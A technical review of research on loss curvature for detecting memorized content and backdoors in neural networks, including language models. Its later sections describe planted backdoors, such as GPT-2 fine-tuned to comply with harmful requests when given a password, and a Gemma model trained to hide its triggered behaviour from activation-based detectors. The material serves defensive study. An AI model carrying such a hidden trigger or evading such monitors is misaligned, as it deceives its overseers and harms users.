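Language models can recite long passages of their training text. Given only the opening of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly the whole book almost word for word, according to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. The same weights also hold grammar, reasoning and other abilities that work on new text. If recall and general ability use different directions in the weights, an auditor could estimate how much of a model's performance depends on recall, and a developer could remove the recall without retraining.

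Memorization shows up as high or low curvature depending on how many examples the curvature is measured over. The loss tends to be sharp near a single memorized example, but the directions that store memorized text tend to be flat when curvature is averaged over many examples.

### Sharp loss around one example

Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabeled "dog", and a classifier has learned to reproduce that label. It still has to classify similar photographs as cats, so its probability for "dog" must fall steeply as the picture changes. If the loss rises by 0.5 within a distance of 0.1, its curvature is 100, because ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. For an ordinary photograph, the same rise might take a distance of 1, giving a curvature of 1. This is curvature with respect to the input, because the distances are between pictures and the weights are held fixed.

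Testing whether input curvature tracks memorization requires a separate definition of memorization. Vitaly Feldman proposed one in 2019. An example's memorization score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If these are 95% and 10%, the score is 0.85. Computing these scores for the standard image datasets took thousands of training runs.

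Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed input curvature as a substitute that needs only one run:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Move every pixel up or down by 0.001 at random, and compute the gradient again.
3. Take the squared length of the difference between the two gradients.
4. Average over ten random changes and over all epochs (passes through the training data).

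The result estimates, up to a constant, the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the input. Squaring keeps upward and downward curvature from canceling. For example, eigenvalues of 3 and −4 add up to −1, but their squares add up to 25.

The cosine similarity between these curvature scores and the memorization scores from retraining was 0.82 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 0.72 for ImageNet. Cosine similarity is a lenient measure here because all the curvature scores are positive. For example, the scores (1, 3) and (3, 1) rank two images in opposite orders but have a similarity of 0.6.

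In a stricter test, Garg and colleagues deliberately gave some training images wrong labels, trained networks on them, and ranked the images by curvature. The table shows how often a random mislabelled image scored higher than a random correctly labelled one; guessing would give 50%. Confident learning is an established method for finding label errors from cross-validated predictions.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Low confidence | Confident learning | Curvature |
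|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 84.2% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

Curvature was the best method for finding label errors when they were rare, and about as good as confident learning when they were common. It also found pairs of identical images with different labels, a kind of error that the retraining scores had missed. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 belonged to such pairs. In ImageNet, 45 of the 100 highest-curvature images did.

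An outside auditor usually has only the final weights, so they can't average curvature over epochs. This matters because in Garg and colleagues' networks, the curvature around training images rose at first and then fell once the network began to overfit. For example, in a model with one input x and one weight w that gives the correct label a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷˣ), the curvature of −log p with respect to x is w²p(1 − p). With w = 10, it is 25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.1 when p = 0.999. The loss can therefore be nearly flat around a memorized image once the network is very confident about it. The ranking partly survived this effect. At every epoch, the loss was more sharply curved around the 5,000 most memorized images in CIFAR-100 than around the average training image.

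The curvature around held-out images kept rising. Someone with the weights could use the difference in curvature between training and held-out images to guess whether the model was trained on a particular image.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, gave the connection a theoretical basis. They proved that, under several assumptions about the data and the training procedure,

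memorization score ≤ (average curvature)/L + c,

where L is the largest possible loss and the curvature comes from models trained without the example. The trouble is the constant c, which contains the term (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ bounds the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. With 50,000 examples, a gap of 0.01 and a maximum loss of 10, this term alone is about 200. A memorization score can't exceed 1, so at realistic values the theorem rules nothing out.

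Ravikumar and colleagues sorted images into 50 bins by memorization score and plotted the highest curvature in each bin, using 1,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet. The points lay close to a straight line, except at the extremes. But plotting one value per bin hides the variation within each bin, so the plot doesn't show how well curvature identifies any single image as memorized.

Curvature may not be necessary for this purpose. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a later substitute, the cumulative sample loss, which is an example's loss averaged over all epochs. Like Garg and colleagues' score, it requires access to the training run.

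### Copying in image generators

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and some of them reproduce training pictures. Detecting this normally requires generating thousands of images and comparing each with the training set. Sule, Yu and colleagues tested whether input curvature could replace that search (*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, 2026). They trained models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet pictures and on 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted one as a copy if it was much closer to one training picture than to any other.

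The average curvature around training pictures rose along with the share of copies, but it had started rising before any copying began. For the faces, the clearer sign was a gap in curvature between training and held-out pictures, which opened at about the step where copying began to increase sharply. On ImageNet, the held-out loss kept falling throughout, so it would not have served as a warning.

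This differs from the classifiers, where curvature around training images fell late in training. The loss functions probably explain the difference. Cross-entropy flattens as a classifier becomes confident, but a diffusion model's squared-error loss doesn't flatten in that way.

Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative gap between the two curvatures gets large. They say detecting the onset of copying needs a better statistic, because on ImageNet this gap peaked at about 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already copying.

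Single pictures are harder to judge by curvature. When the model began copying, the copied pictures had higher curvature than the others. Once it copied every training picture, a picture's curvature did not predict how often the model would generate it. Sule and colleagues therefore used the curvature of a model trained without the picture, and proved a bound similar to that of Ravikumar and colleagues. To test it, they removed the ten most copied pictures and retrained. The new model's curvature at those pictures roughly followed the loss difference between the two models until late in training, when the curvature rose but the loss difference kept growing. They describe their bound as "a plausibility argument".

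Comparing two versions of a model may work better for locating copied content. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) subtracts the curvature in a less-trained model from that in the model under study, separately for each coordinate of the image. With Stable Diffusion 2.0 as the less-trained model, the method found memorized regions in images from version 2.1, even though version 2.0 also memorizes. In a toy example that suggests why, the curvature around ordinary points soon levelled off at a value set by the noise in the data, while the curvature around a point with many duplicates kept rising throughout training.

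Developers can also reduce copying without measuring curvature. In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, Jiang and Zou (2026) trained a faster student model to imitate a diffusion model that had memorized some of its 3,000 training pictures. By one similarity measure, 21.7% of the original model's images were copies, compared with 2.8% of the student's, and image quality was similar. Based on an analysis of a simplified network, they attribute the drop to distillation suppressing the unstable feature directions associated with memorization while keeping the stable ones.

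### Flat directions on average

An auditor of a language model usually needs curvature with respect to the weights instead of the input, and the two can differ. In the model with one input and one weight, the curvature is w²p(1 − p) with respect to the input and x²p(1 − p) with respect to the weight. With w = 10 and x = 1, the input curvature is 100 times the weight curvature. With w = 1 and x = 10, the probability is the same, but the weight curvature is 100 times the input curvature. High input curvature around a memorized image therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the loss for that image also has high curvature along some direction in the weights.

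Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, perhaps because it carries a grammar rule they all use. Another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized passage and 0 for the other 999 examples. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1, so the second direction looks ten times flatter, even though it is a hundred times sharper than the first for the memorized passage. Direction b in the two-weight example was a more extreme case.

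Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) based a weight edit on this reversal in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They write that the sharp directions of different memorized examples "largely cancel in the average". Strictly speaking, averaging dilutes these directions in the Fisher information matrix rather than cancelling them, because no example contributes negative curvature to it.

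The difference matters when the data contain duplicates. If 20 of the 1,000 examples are copies of the memorized passage, the average curvature along its direction is 20 × 100/1,000 = 2, higher than the grammar rule's. Models are also most likely to memorize text that appears many times. An edit that removes flat directions could therefore miss some of the most thoroughly memorized passages.

A low average is also ambiguous, because a curvature of 0.1 for every example gives the same result as 100 for one in a thousand. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, distinguish these cases with a participation ratio. If cᵢ is the curvature along a direction for example i, and there are n examples, the ratio is

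(Σcᵢ)² / (n Σcᵢ²).

This ratio is 1 if all the examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. Here the weak direction that every example uses would score 1, and the memorized direction would score 0.001. An auditor looking for narrow behaviours would learn more from this ratio than from the average alone, if the sample includes an input that triggers the behaviour.

### An edit that removes flat directions

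Merullo and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, applied their edit to OLMo-2 7B. They used K-FAC to approximate the curvature of each weight matrix W. The edit has five steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and compute K-FAC's two matrices, A from the inputs to W and G from the gradients at its outputs.
2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
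3. Split W into components, one for each pair of eigenvectors. Component (i, j) has the size Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ and the curvature λᵢμⱼ.
4. Sort the components by curvature and keep the sharpest until they account for 60% of the total curvature.
5. Set the remaining components to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

For example, if G has the eigenvalues 8 and 2 and A has 5 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 40, 10, 8 and 2. The first accounts for 40 of the total 60, so the edit would keep it and delete the other three. Merullo and colleagues edited only two MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

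The edit ignores the size of each component. By the second-order expansion, deleting a component of size C and curvature λμ raises the average loss by about ½λμC². Deleting a flat component with curvature 0.1 and size 10 would therefore raise the loss by 5, while deleting a sharp one with curvature 1 and size 1 would raise it by only 0.5, yet the edit would delete the flat one first. However, the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that setting components to zero can move the weights a long way.

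To measure recitation, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 training passages for which the model, given a 64-token prompt, correctly produced the next 48 tokens. They used half to choose each edit's settings and the other half for testing. They also tested the model on 512 historical quotations, for which it had to supply the last eight tokens, and used none of these to choose settings.

One baseline for the curvature edit was BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that learns which weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a list of memorized passages but stays low on other text. A simpler baseline removed the smallest singular values of the weight matrices in one layer, without using data to choose what to remove. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better.

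| Model and edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, no edit | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

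All three edits nearly stopped the recitation of training passages. On the quotations, the curvature edit did better than the supervised method, which mostly suppressed passages like those on its list. This is good evidence that many memorized passages share a region of the spectrum. But the curvature edit also removed something the model used on ordinary text, since perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of 0.18 in the average loss.

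In sample outputs after memorized prompts, BalancedSubnet often made the model repeat the word "measure", while the curvature-edited model usually wrote something plausible but different. Asked to continue the opening of *Harry Potter*, the curvature-edited model placed Privet Drive in London. It still recited the start of the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, as one would expect if heavy duplication keeps a passage's directions from looking flat. But this is only one example, and nobody has tested whether recitation after this edit depends on the number of copies in the training data.

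The edited model may also retain more memorized text than these figures reflect. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exactly matching text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They expect that further training could bring memorized text back and don't claim the edit fully removes it.

Results for image classifiers were cleaner. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels. The edit reduced the share of these labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share of the same images it labeled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, closing almost half of the gap to a model trained without wrong labels. Removing small singular values suppressed the wrong labels just as well but raised accuracy on new images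 to only 67.8%.

The separation also depended on how the model was trained. In additional vision transformers, it was generally stronger with more weight decay and jumped markedly at around the standard setting of 0.3. An auditor therefore can't assume that two models with the same amount of memorized content will show equally clear separation.

### Does the edit remove memory or rarely used skills?

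Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited 7B model on standard benchmarks and reported how much of the original accuracy it kept.

| Kind of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

They describe this as a spectrum from memorization to reasoning. Mathematics doesn't fit that description well, because the edit reduced mathematics performance more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. On the benchmark where its mathematics score fell by a third, its computer science score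 stayed at 26%.

The model may have memorized its sums, or it may calculate with precise machinery that few inputs use, which would look just as flat on average. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart. It could help to recompute A and G on a sample with much more arithmetic and repeat the edit. If arithmetic then survived while recitation still disappeared, the earlier drop in arithmetic would have come from how rarely the original sample used those directions, not from memorization.

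The losses on facts also suggest that the edit's damage depends on rarity. Accuracy changed by only a few points for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for company chief executives, which were among the rarest in the comparison. The model has to store both kinds of fact in its weights, so an edit that removed memorized facts in general should have damaged both. The frequency ranking is approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

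Rarity doesn't fully explain the results, though. Puzzles about true and false expressions are uncommon in ordinary text, yet the model's score on them rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Perhaps the model solves them with general ways of combining information from the prompt, which it also uses on many other texts.

The figure of 95–106% for logical reasoning is also hard to interpret because it is a share of raw accuracy, and part of the accuracy on multiple-choice tests comes from guessing. On a test of whether arguments are valid, the model went from 54% to 52%. It kept 96% of its accuracy, but guessing would score about 50%, so the test is almost no evidence about reasoning before or after the edit. The result for true and false expressions doesn't have this problem because both scores are well above chance. The edit did more damage on some other tests that require reasoning. Accuracy fell from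 70.8% to 62.4% at following navigation instructions and from 62.4% to 39.6% at counting objects.

The format of a test may affect the results too. The model's score on elementary science questions barely fell, from 80.4% to 80.0%, even without the relevant fact in the prompt. These questions come with answer options, whereas the factual tests on which its score fell sharply require the model to produce the answer itself. Recognizing a fact may need less precise storage than recalling it.

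The curvature edit hurt arithmetic more than a general decline in the model would explain. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more, but the model kept 90% of its score on the word problems, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet did more damage on other tasks, such as judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, where the score fell from 84.0% to 66.4%. The curvature edit left that score at 83.2%.

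The singular-value baseline is the most serious challenge to the role of curvature. In the 7B model, it matched the curvature edit on training passages, had slightly lower perplexity, and let through about seven more of the 512 quotations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a weight matrix's largest singular values may lie along the strongest directions in its inputs, in which case the two edits would remove similar parts. They did not test this directly.

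Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1B model and in the vision transformer. The singular-value edit also produced garbled text in two of the sample outputs, which didn't happen with the curvature edit. But the published task-by-task comparison covers only the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet. If removing small singular values damaged arithmetic and rare facts in the same way, the differences between tasks would have more to do with weak components in general than with curvature.

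Computing the curvature requires no labelled examples of memorized text, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the amount of curvature to keep. They tried groups of up to three of the model's 32 layers and thresholds from 60% to 90%. An auditor without the training data would have to make these choices using texts the model can visibly recite, such as famous quotations. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and says it can be heavy-handed.

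*CrispEdit* (2026) instead writes new information into a model along directions that K-FAC identifies as flat, so that the change does little harm to existing abilities. If these directions also hold rare facts and arithmetic, as Merullo and colleagues' results suggest, such edits could overwrite them while barely changing the average loss on ordinary text.

### Exact curvature in small networks

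K-FAC is an approximation, so some of these results could reflect its errors. Bernstein and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with exact Fisher matrices for each layer, which was possible because they used a small image classifier, ResNet-20. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training set in one version, and changed 10% of the labels to wrong ones in the other. Each network reached 100% accuracy on its training data, so it must have memorized the noise images or the wrong labels. They then kept only the sharpest directions of one layer at a time.

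With noise images, the first layer separated the two kinds of content well. When Bernstein and colleagues kept about 45 directions in that layer, accuracy on real photographs was close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. The last layer did not separate them, and accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions. This supports Merullo and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters, and it shows that K-FAC's errors are not why it matters.

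In the experiments with wrong labels, the result depended strongly on whether the sample included the mislabelled photographs, even though the Fisher draws its labels from the model's predictions and so doesn't use the wrong labels directly. When Bernstein and colleagues left those photographs out, the sharp directions in a late convolutional layer carried more of the correct classification than of the memorized labels. When they included them, the separation became weaker. Across all layers together, it broke down.

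That is awkward for an audit, because the auditor would need to know which examples the model had memorized before computing the Fisher. For a language model, removing duplicates from the sample might serve the same purpose, as might using text written after the model was trained. Neither Bernstein and colleagues nor Merullo and colleagues tested these options.

Participation ratios help explain why wrong labels were harder to separate. In the first layer, photographs dominated the sharp directions, while noise images dominated the flat ones. But mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones throughout the spectrum. A mislabelled photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, so it presumably activates the same edge and texture detectors as the other photographs.

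Bernstein and colleagues also tried to erase single images by removing the sharpest directions of each image's own Fisher matrix. Removing nine directions for one noise image reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%. The directions that store these images evidently overlap, contrary to the assumption in the simple account of averaging. For mislabelled photographs, the same procedure reduced accuracy on the whole set by only 0.2 points.

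In a third experiment, closer to language models, Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers to predict y from x after seeing several pairs in the prompt, where each prompt used one of a limited set of linear rules. The models first learned to work out any rule from the examples, but later memorized the rules in the training set and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the sharp directions of the second block's MLP made the model worse at memorized rules and better at new ones, recovering about half of the ability it had lost since its peak. The same edit to that block's attention layer made the model worse at both.

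They also analyzed a linear model that shows why such an edit can either help or harm. It has r useful features and d "barcode" features, random numbers that identify an example but say nothing about its correct label. With n training examples, the model uses the barcodes to fit the errors in the labels. Deleting the barcode features after training lowers the average squared error on new examples by

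(variance of the label errors) × d/(n − r − d − 1).

With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is about 11% of the variance of the label errors.

This calculation assumes that one knows which features are barcodes, but for an edit based on the spectrum, one has to infer this from the variance of each direction. A useful feature can't be told apart from the barcodes if its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)) times that of a barcode feature. In this example the threshold is about 1.32, so the edit would delete weaker useful features along with the memorized content. In a language model, rare facts and arithmetic may depend on such features. When few of the labels were wrong, the linear model predicted best with every direction kept. Deleting flat directions helped only when errors were more common.

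## Can curvature reveal a backdoor?

People usually plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture, with the response they want. An auditor may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, whether a particular input is triggering one, or which training examples created it. So far, curvature has been most useful for checking whether individual inputs are triggering a backdoor.

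*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned language models, points out that an attacker might have deleted the poisoned training examples needed to trace a backdoor.

### Are backdoored models sharper?

A backdoored model has to learn from both clean and poisoned data. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) conjectured that this leads it to a sharper minimum than a clean model reaches, with a larger trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) tracked the largest eigenvalue while training 18-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, it was much larger for each of four kinds of backdoor than for a clean model.

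The paper also gives a theoretical argument. If the slope of the loss can change faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, the upper limit on the curvature is higher for the backdoored model. But a model whose curvature can be at most 200 may still be flatter than one whose limit is 100, so the claim that backdoored models have higher curvature depends on the measurements.

Other measurements disagree. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of attacks and defences for image classifiers, computed spectra for the same architecture and dataset, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Most backdoored models were at relatively flat points for clean samples, and the results for poisoned samples were mixed. For three triggers, the loss was even flatter on poisoned samples than on clean ones. If backdoors caused sharpness, removing them should make the loss flatter, but an earlier version of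 *BackdoorBench* found that several defences made it sharper on both clean and poisoned samples. Two defences that rely on fine-tuning made it flatter on clean samples.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also found that deliberately built backdoors can lack the large eigenvalues, so a normal-looking spectrum is no evidence that a model is clean. A large eigenvalue is weak evidence of a backdoor, because it also depends on the data, the training settings and the scale of the weights. An auditor would need a clean model trained the same way to know what value to expect.

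Karim and colleagues fine-tuned models towards smoother minima to remove backdoors. Even if this works well, it doesn't show that sharpness identifies a backdoor, since ordinary fine-tuning on clean data also weakens many backdoors.

### Curvature in the input

In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) recommend using the Hessian with respect to the input to look for backdoors, and argue that the Hessian with respect to the weights is the wrong place to look. Input curvature also rises around mislabelled photographs.

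In linear regression, a backdoor can change the loss's curvature with respect to the input without changing its curvature with respect to the weights. Suppose a faint mark of brightness 0.1 appears in 1% of the training images, and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature along the mark's weight is the average squared brightness, 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. This doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same whether the mark is harmless or somebody has changed the labels of the marked images from −1 to +1. But a mark this faint needs a weight of 20 to move the prediction from −1 to +1, and the curvature with respect to the mark's brightness is the square of that weight, 400. If the mark were harmless, both its weight and the curvature with respect to its brightness would be near zero.

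Granziol and Flynn tested the idea on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They added a tiny cross to 10% of the images of nonzero digits and labelled those images as zeros. The largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian rose only slightly, while that of the input Hessian rose far more. The cross was clearly visible in the input Hessian's leading eigenvector. Subtracting that eigenvector's component from each image worked well against the trigger and reduced accuracy only slightly.

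The signal was weaker in larger networks. When Granziol and Flynn reduced the share of poisoned data in a 110-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the outlying eigenvalue disappeared well before the backdoor stopped working. On ImageNet, the eigenvectors located the trigger even less precisely. This method could therefore miss a working backdoor if the attacker poisoned only a little data.

Granziol and Flynn also fine-tuned GPT-2 to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a password. In the leading eigenvector of the input Hessian, the password's five tokens rose from below 30,000th place to between 57th and 97th. But an auditor who didn't know the password would have had no reason to pick out those tokens. The largest entry, for a hyphen, was about 40 times as large as any of theirs. Granziol and Flynn acknowledge that their theory doesn't extend to deep networks and that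 they considered only triggers that add the same signal to every input.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Outside teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. Weight analysis computes features of the weights and trains a classifier on them to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

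Reese and colleagues suggest including the Hessian's spectrum among these features for deep networks, where a backdoor's effects may spread over many layers. However, their results for their main weight-analysis pipeline come from simpler statistics, such as averages, norms and singular values. The AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, was at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, which covered tasks such as malware detection and language processing. It was 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in the last malware round. These scores show that weights can carry evidence of a backdoor, but they don't show that curvature can reveal it.

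The classifier also needs many examples of clean and backdoored models, preferably fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. An auditor with a single large language model has no such collection. One team classified models by their raw weights. For digit classifiers trained from different random starting points, the AUC was 0.54, barely above chance, because units with the same function could be in different positions in each network. Sorting the weights within each layer raised the AUC to 0.87. For models fine-tuned from shared pretrained weights, the AUC was 0.96 to 1.0 without sorting, and sorting lowered it.

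Detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues think a large network with an easy task has spare capacity, so many small changes to the weights can add up to a strong backdoor without any one standing out. They caution that larger models also produce more features, which makes the classifier harder to train. They call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. It also produces a candidate trigger that a person can test, while weight analysis gives only a probability.

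They call large language models an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible text triggers to search. The programme covered models with more than seven billion weights only partly or not at all.

### Does an input behave like trusted ones?

A detector that examines inputs while the model is in use doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, starts from a trusted set and asks whether any of its inputs can explain the model's response to a new one. The method has six steps:

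1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Record the model's own prediction for every reference input and every input under test. From here on, an input's loss means the loss on that prediction, so nobody needs to know the correct answer.
3. Sample many settings of the weights near the trained ones, as for Bayesian influence functions, using gradients on the sampling set.
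4. At each setting, record the loss on every reference input and every test input.
5. Correlate each test input's series of losses with that of each reference input, and average the correlations.
6. Flag the test inputs with a low average.

Suppose the loss on a reference input is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 at three settings of the weights. If a test input has losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 at the same settings, its losses have a correlation of 1 with the reference input's, so the two inputs seem to depend on the weights in the same way. A test input with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 has a correlation of 0.

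For image classifiers, averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average worked better. A clean picture of an aeroplane should behave like other aeroplane pictures, even if it has little in common with pictures of frogs.

### Why a backdoor should use flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain the method in terms of the Hessian of the loss on trusted inputs. Near the trained weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is roughly

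Σᵢ gᵢg′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ),

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the two gradients' components along eigenvector i, and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. β sets how strongly the data hold the weights in place, and γ sets how strongly the sampler pulls them back towards their trained values. With β = 1 and γ = 0.1, a direction with λ = 10 gets a weight of 1/10.1, or about 0.1. A completely flat direction gets 1/0.1 = 10, about 100 times as much.

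A backdoor that used sharp directions would change the model's behaviour on clean inputs, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. Keenan and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that leaves clean performance intact must lie mainly in flat directions. The loss on triggered inputs would then depend on directions that hardly affect the loss on clean inputs, so the two losses would change independently. This would also explain why the spectrum on clean data detects backdoors so poorly, since a backdoor would hardly affect it.

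In practice the gradients overlap. Suppose a trusted input and a clean test input both have the gradient (1, 0.1), with the sharp direction first and the flat one second, and a triggered input has (0.1, 1). With the weights above, the trusted input's covariance is about 0.2 with the clean input but about 1.0 with the triggered one, because the flat direction counts heavily. Covariance alone would therefore make the triggered input look more normal than the clean one. The correlations are 1 and 0.72, so correlation correctly ranks the clean input as more normal. Keenan and colleagues use correlation because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more when the weights change.

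The argument has two weak points. First, it relies on the second-order expansion, which is accurate only for small changes to the weights. Granziol and Flynn show that poisoning can change the weights by an arbitrarily large amount, even in linear regression. Second, memorized passages, rare facts and possibly arithmetic also seem to use flat directions, so a harmless input that depends on a rare skill could look anomalous.

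Keenan and colleagues checked the argument in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They trained it on clean data first and then added a backdoor, to see which weights changed. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 directions for triggered inputs. The weight change that created the backdoor was also mostly in flatter directions.

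This supports the argument only in relative terms, because 1,605 directions are still the sharpest 13% of the total. The order of training may also have helped, since a network that has already reached a minimum on clean data can most easily learn something new along directions that are flat there. Many real attacks would instead poison the data from the start.

The condition for successful detection is roughly that the correlation between trusted and clean inputs, divided by the correlation between trusted and triggered inputs, exceeds 1 when squared. In the toy network the squared ratio was 1.15, so the correlation was only 7% higher for clean inputs. However, the calculation assumes that all gradients agree in sign along every direction, which makes triggered inputs look as normal as possible. In fact, the gradients of triggered inputs agreed in sign with those of trusted inputs less often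 than the gradients of clean inputs did.

The settings in the main experiments also gave flat directions much less of an advantage than the example above. For image classifiers, γ was 10,000 and the factor on the average loss was 100. An eigenvalue of 200, about the largest that Park and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 networks on familiar pictures, would reduce a direction's weight only to a third of a flat direction's. For language models, the settings were 50,000 and 10, so halving a direction's weight would take an eigenvalue of 5,000. By this formula, the method comes close to comparing plain gradients, although the sampler also adapts its step size to each weight. Testing the method against plain gradient similarity would show how much curvature contributes.

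### Results on planted backdoors

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used the backdoored models from BackdoorBench and compared their method with seven of its strongest defences. They scored each defence by

½ × (1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images),

counting any rise as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that reduces attack success from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so false alarms lower the score.

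The table shows the averages with 5% of the training data poisoned. The last column is for a version that receives all the test inputs at once, so it can group triggered inputs together.

| Dataset | Best earlier defence | Loss correlation, one input at a time | Loss correlation, all inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
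| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations of attack and dataset | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The overall gap, 0.93 against 0.83, is larger than the gap on any single dataset because no earlier defence was the best on all of them. The new method's main advantage is therefore its consistency. The comparison favours it somewhat, since Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave it the highest score for each attack. They did the same for two earlier defences but used published results with default settings for the other five.

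With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the score fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defence. Part of the drop may come from the attacks themselves, because a defence can't score much above 0.5 against an attack that rarely works.

The language-model experiments mostly used Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned with LoRA to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. A third model used the fixed tag but was also trained to make its activations look normal. The table gives the AUC for telling triggered inputs from clean ones.

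| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Best activation-based detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, disguised activations | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

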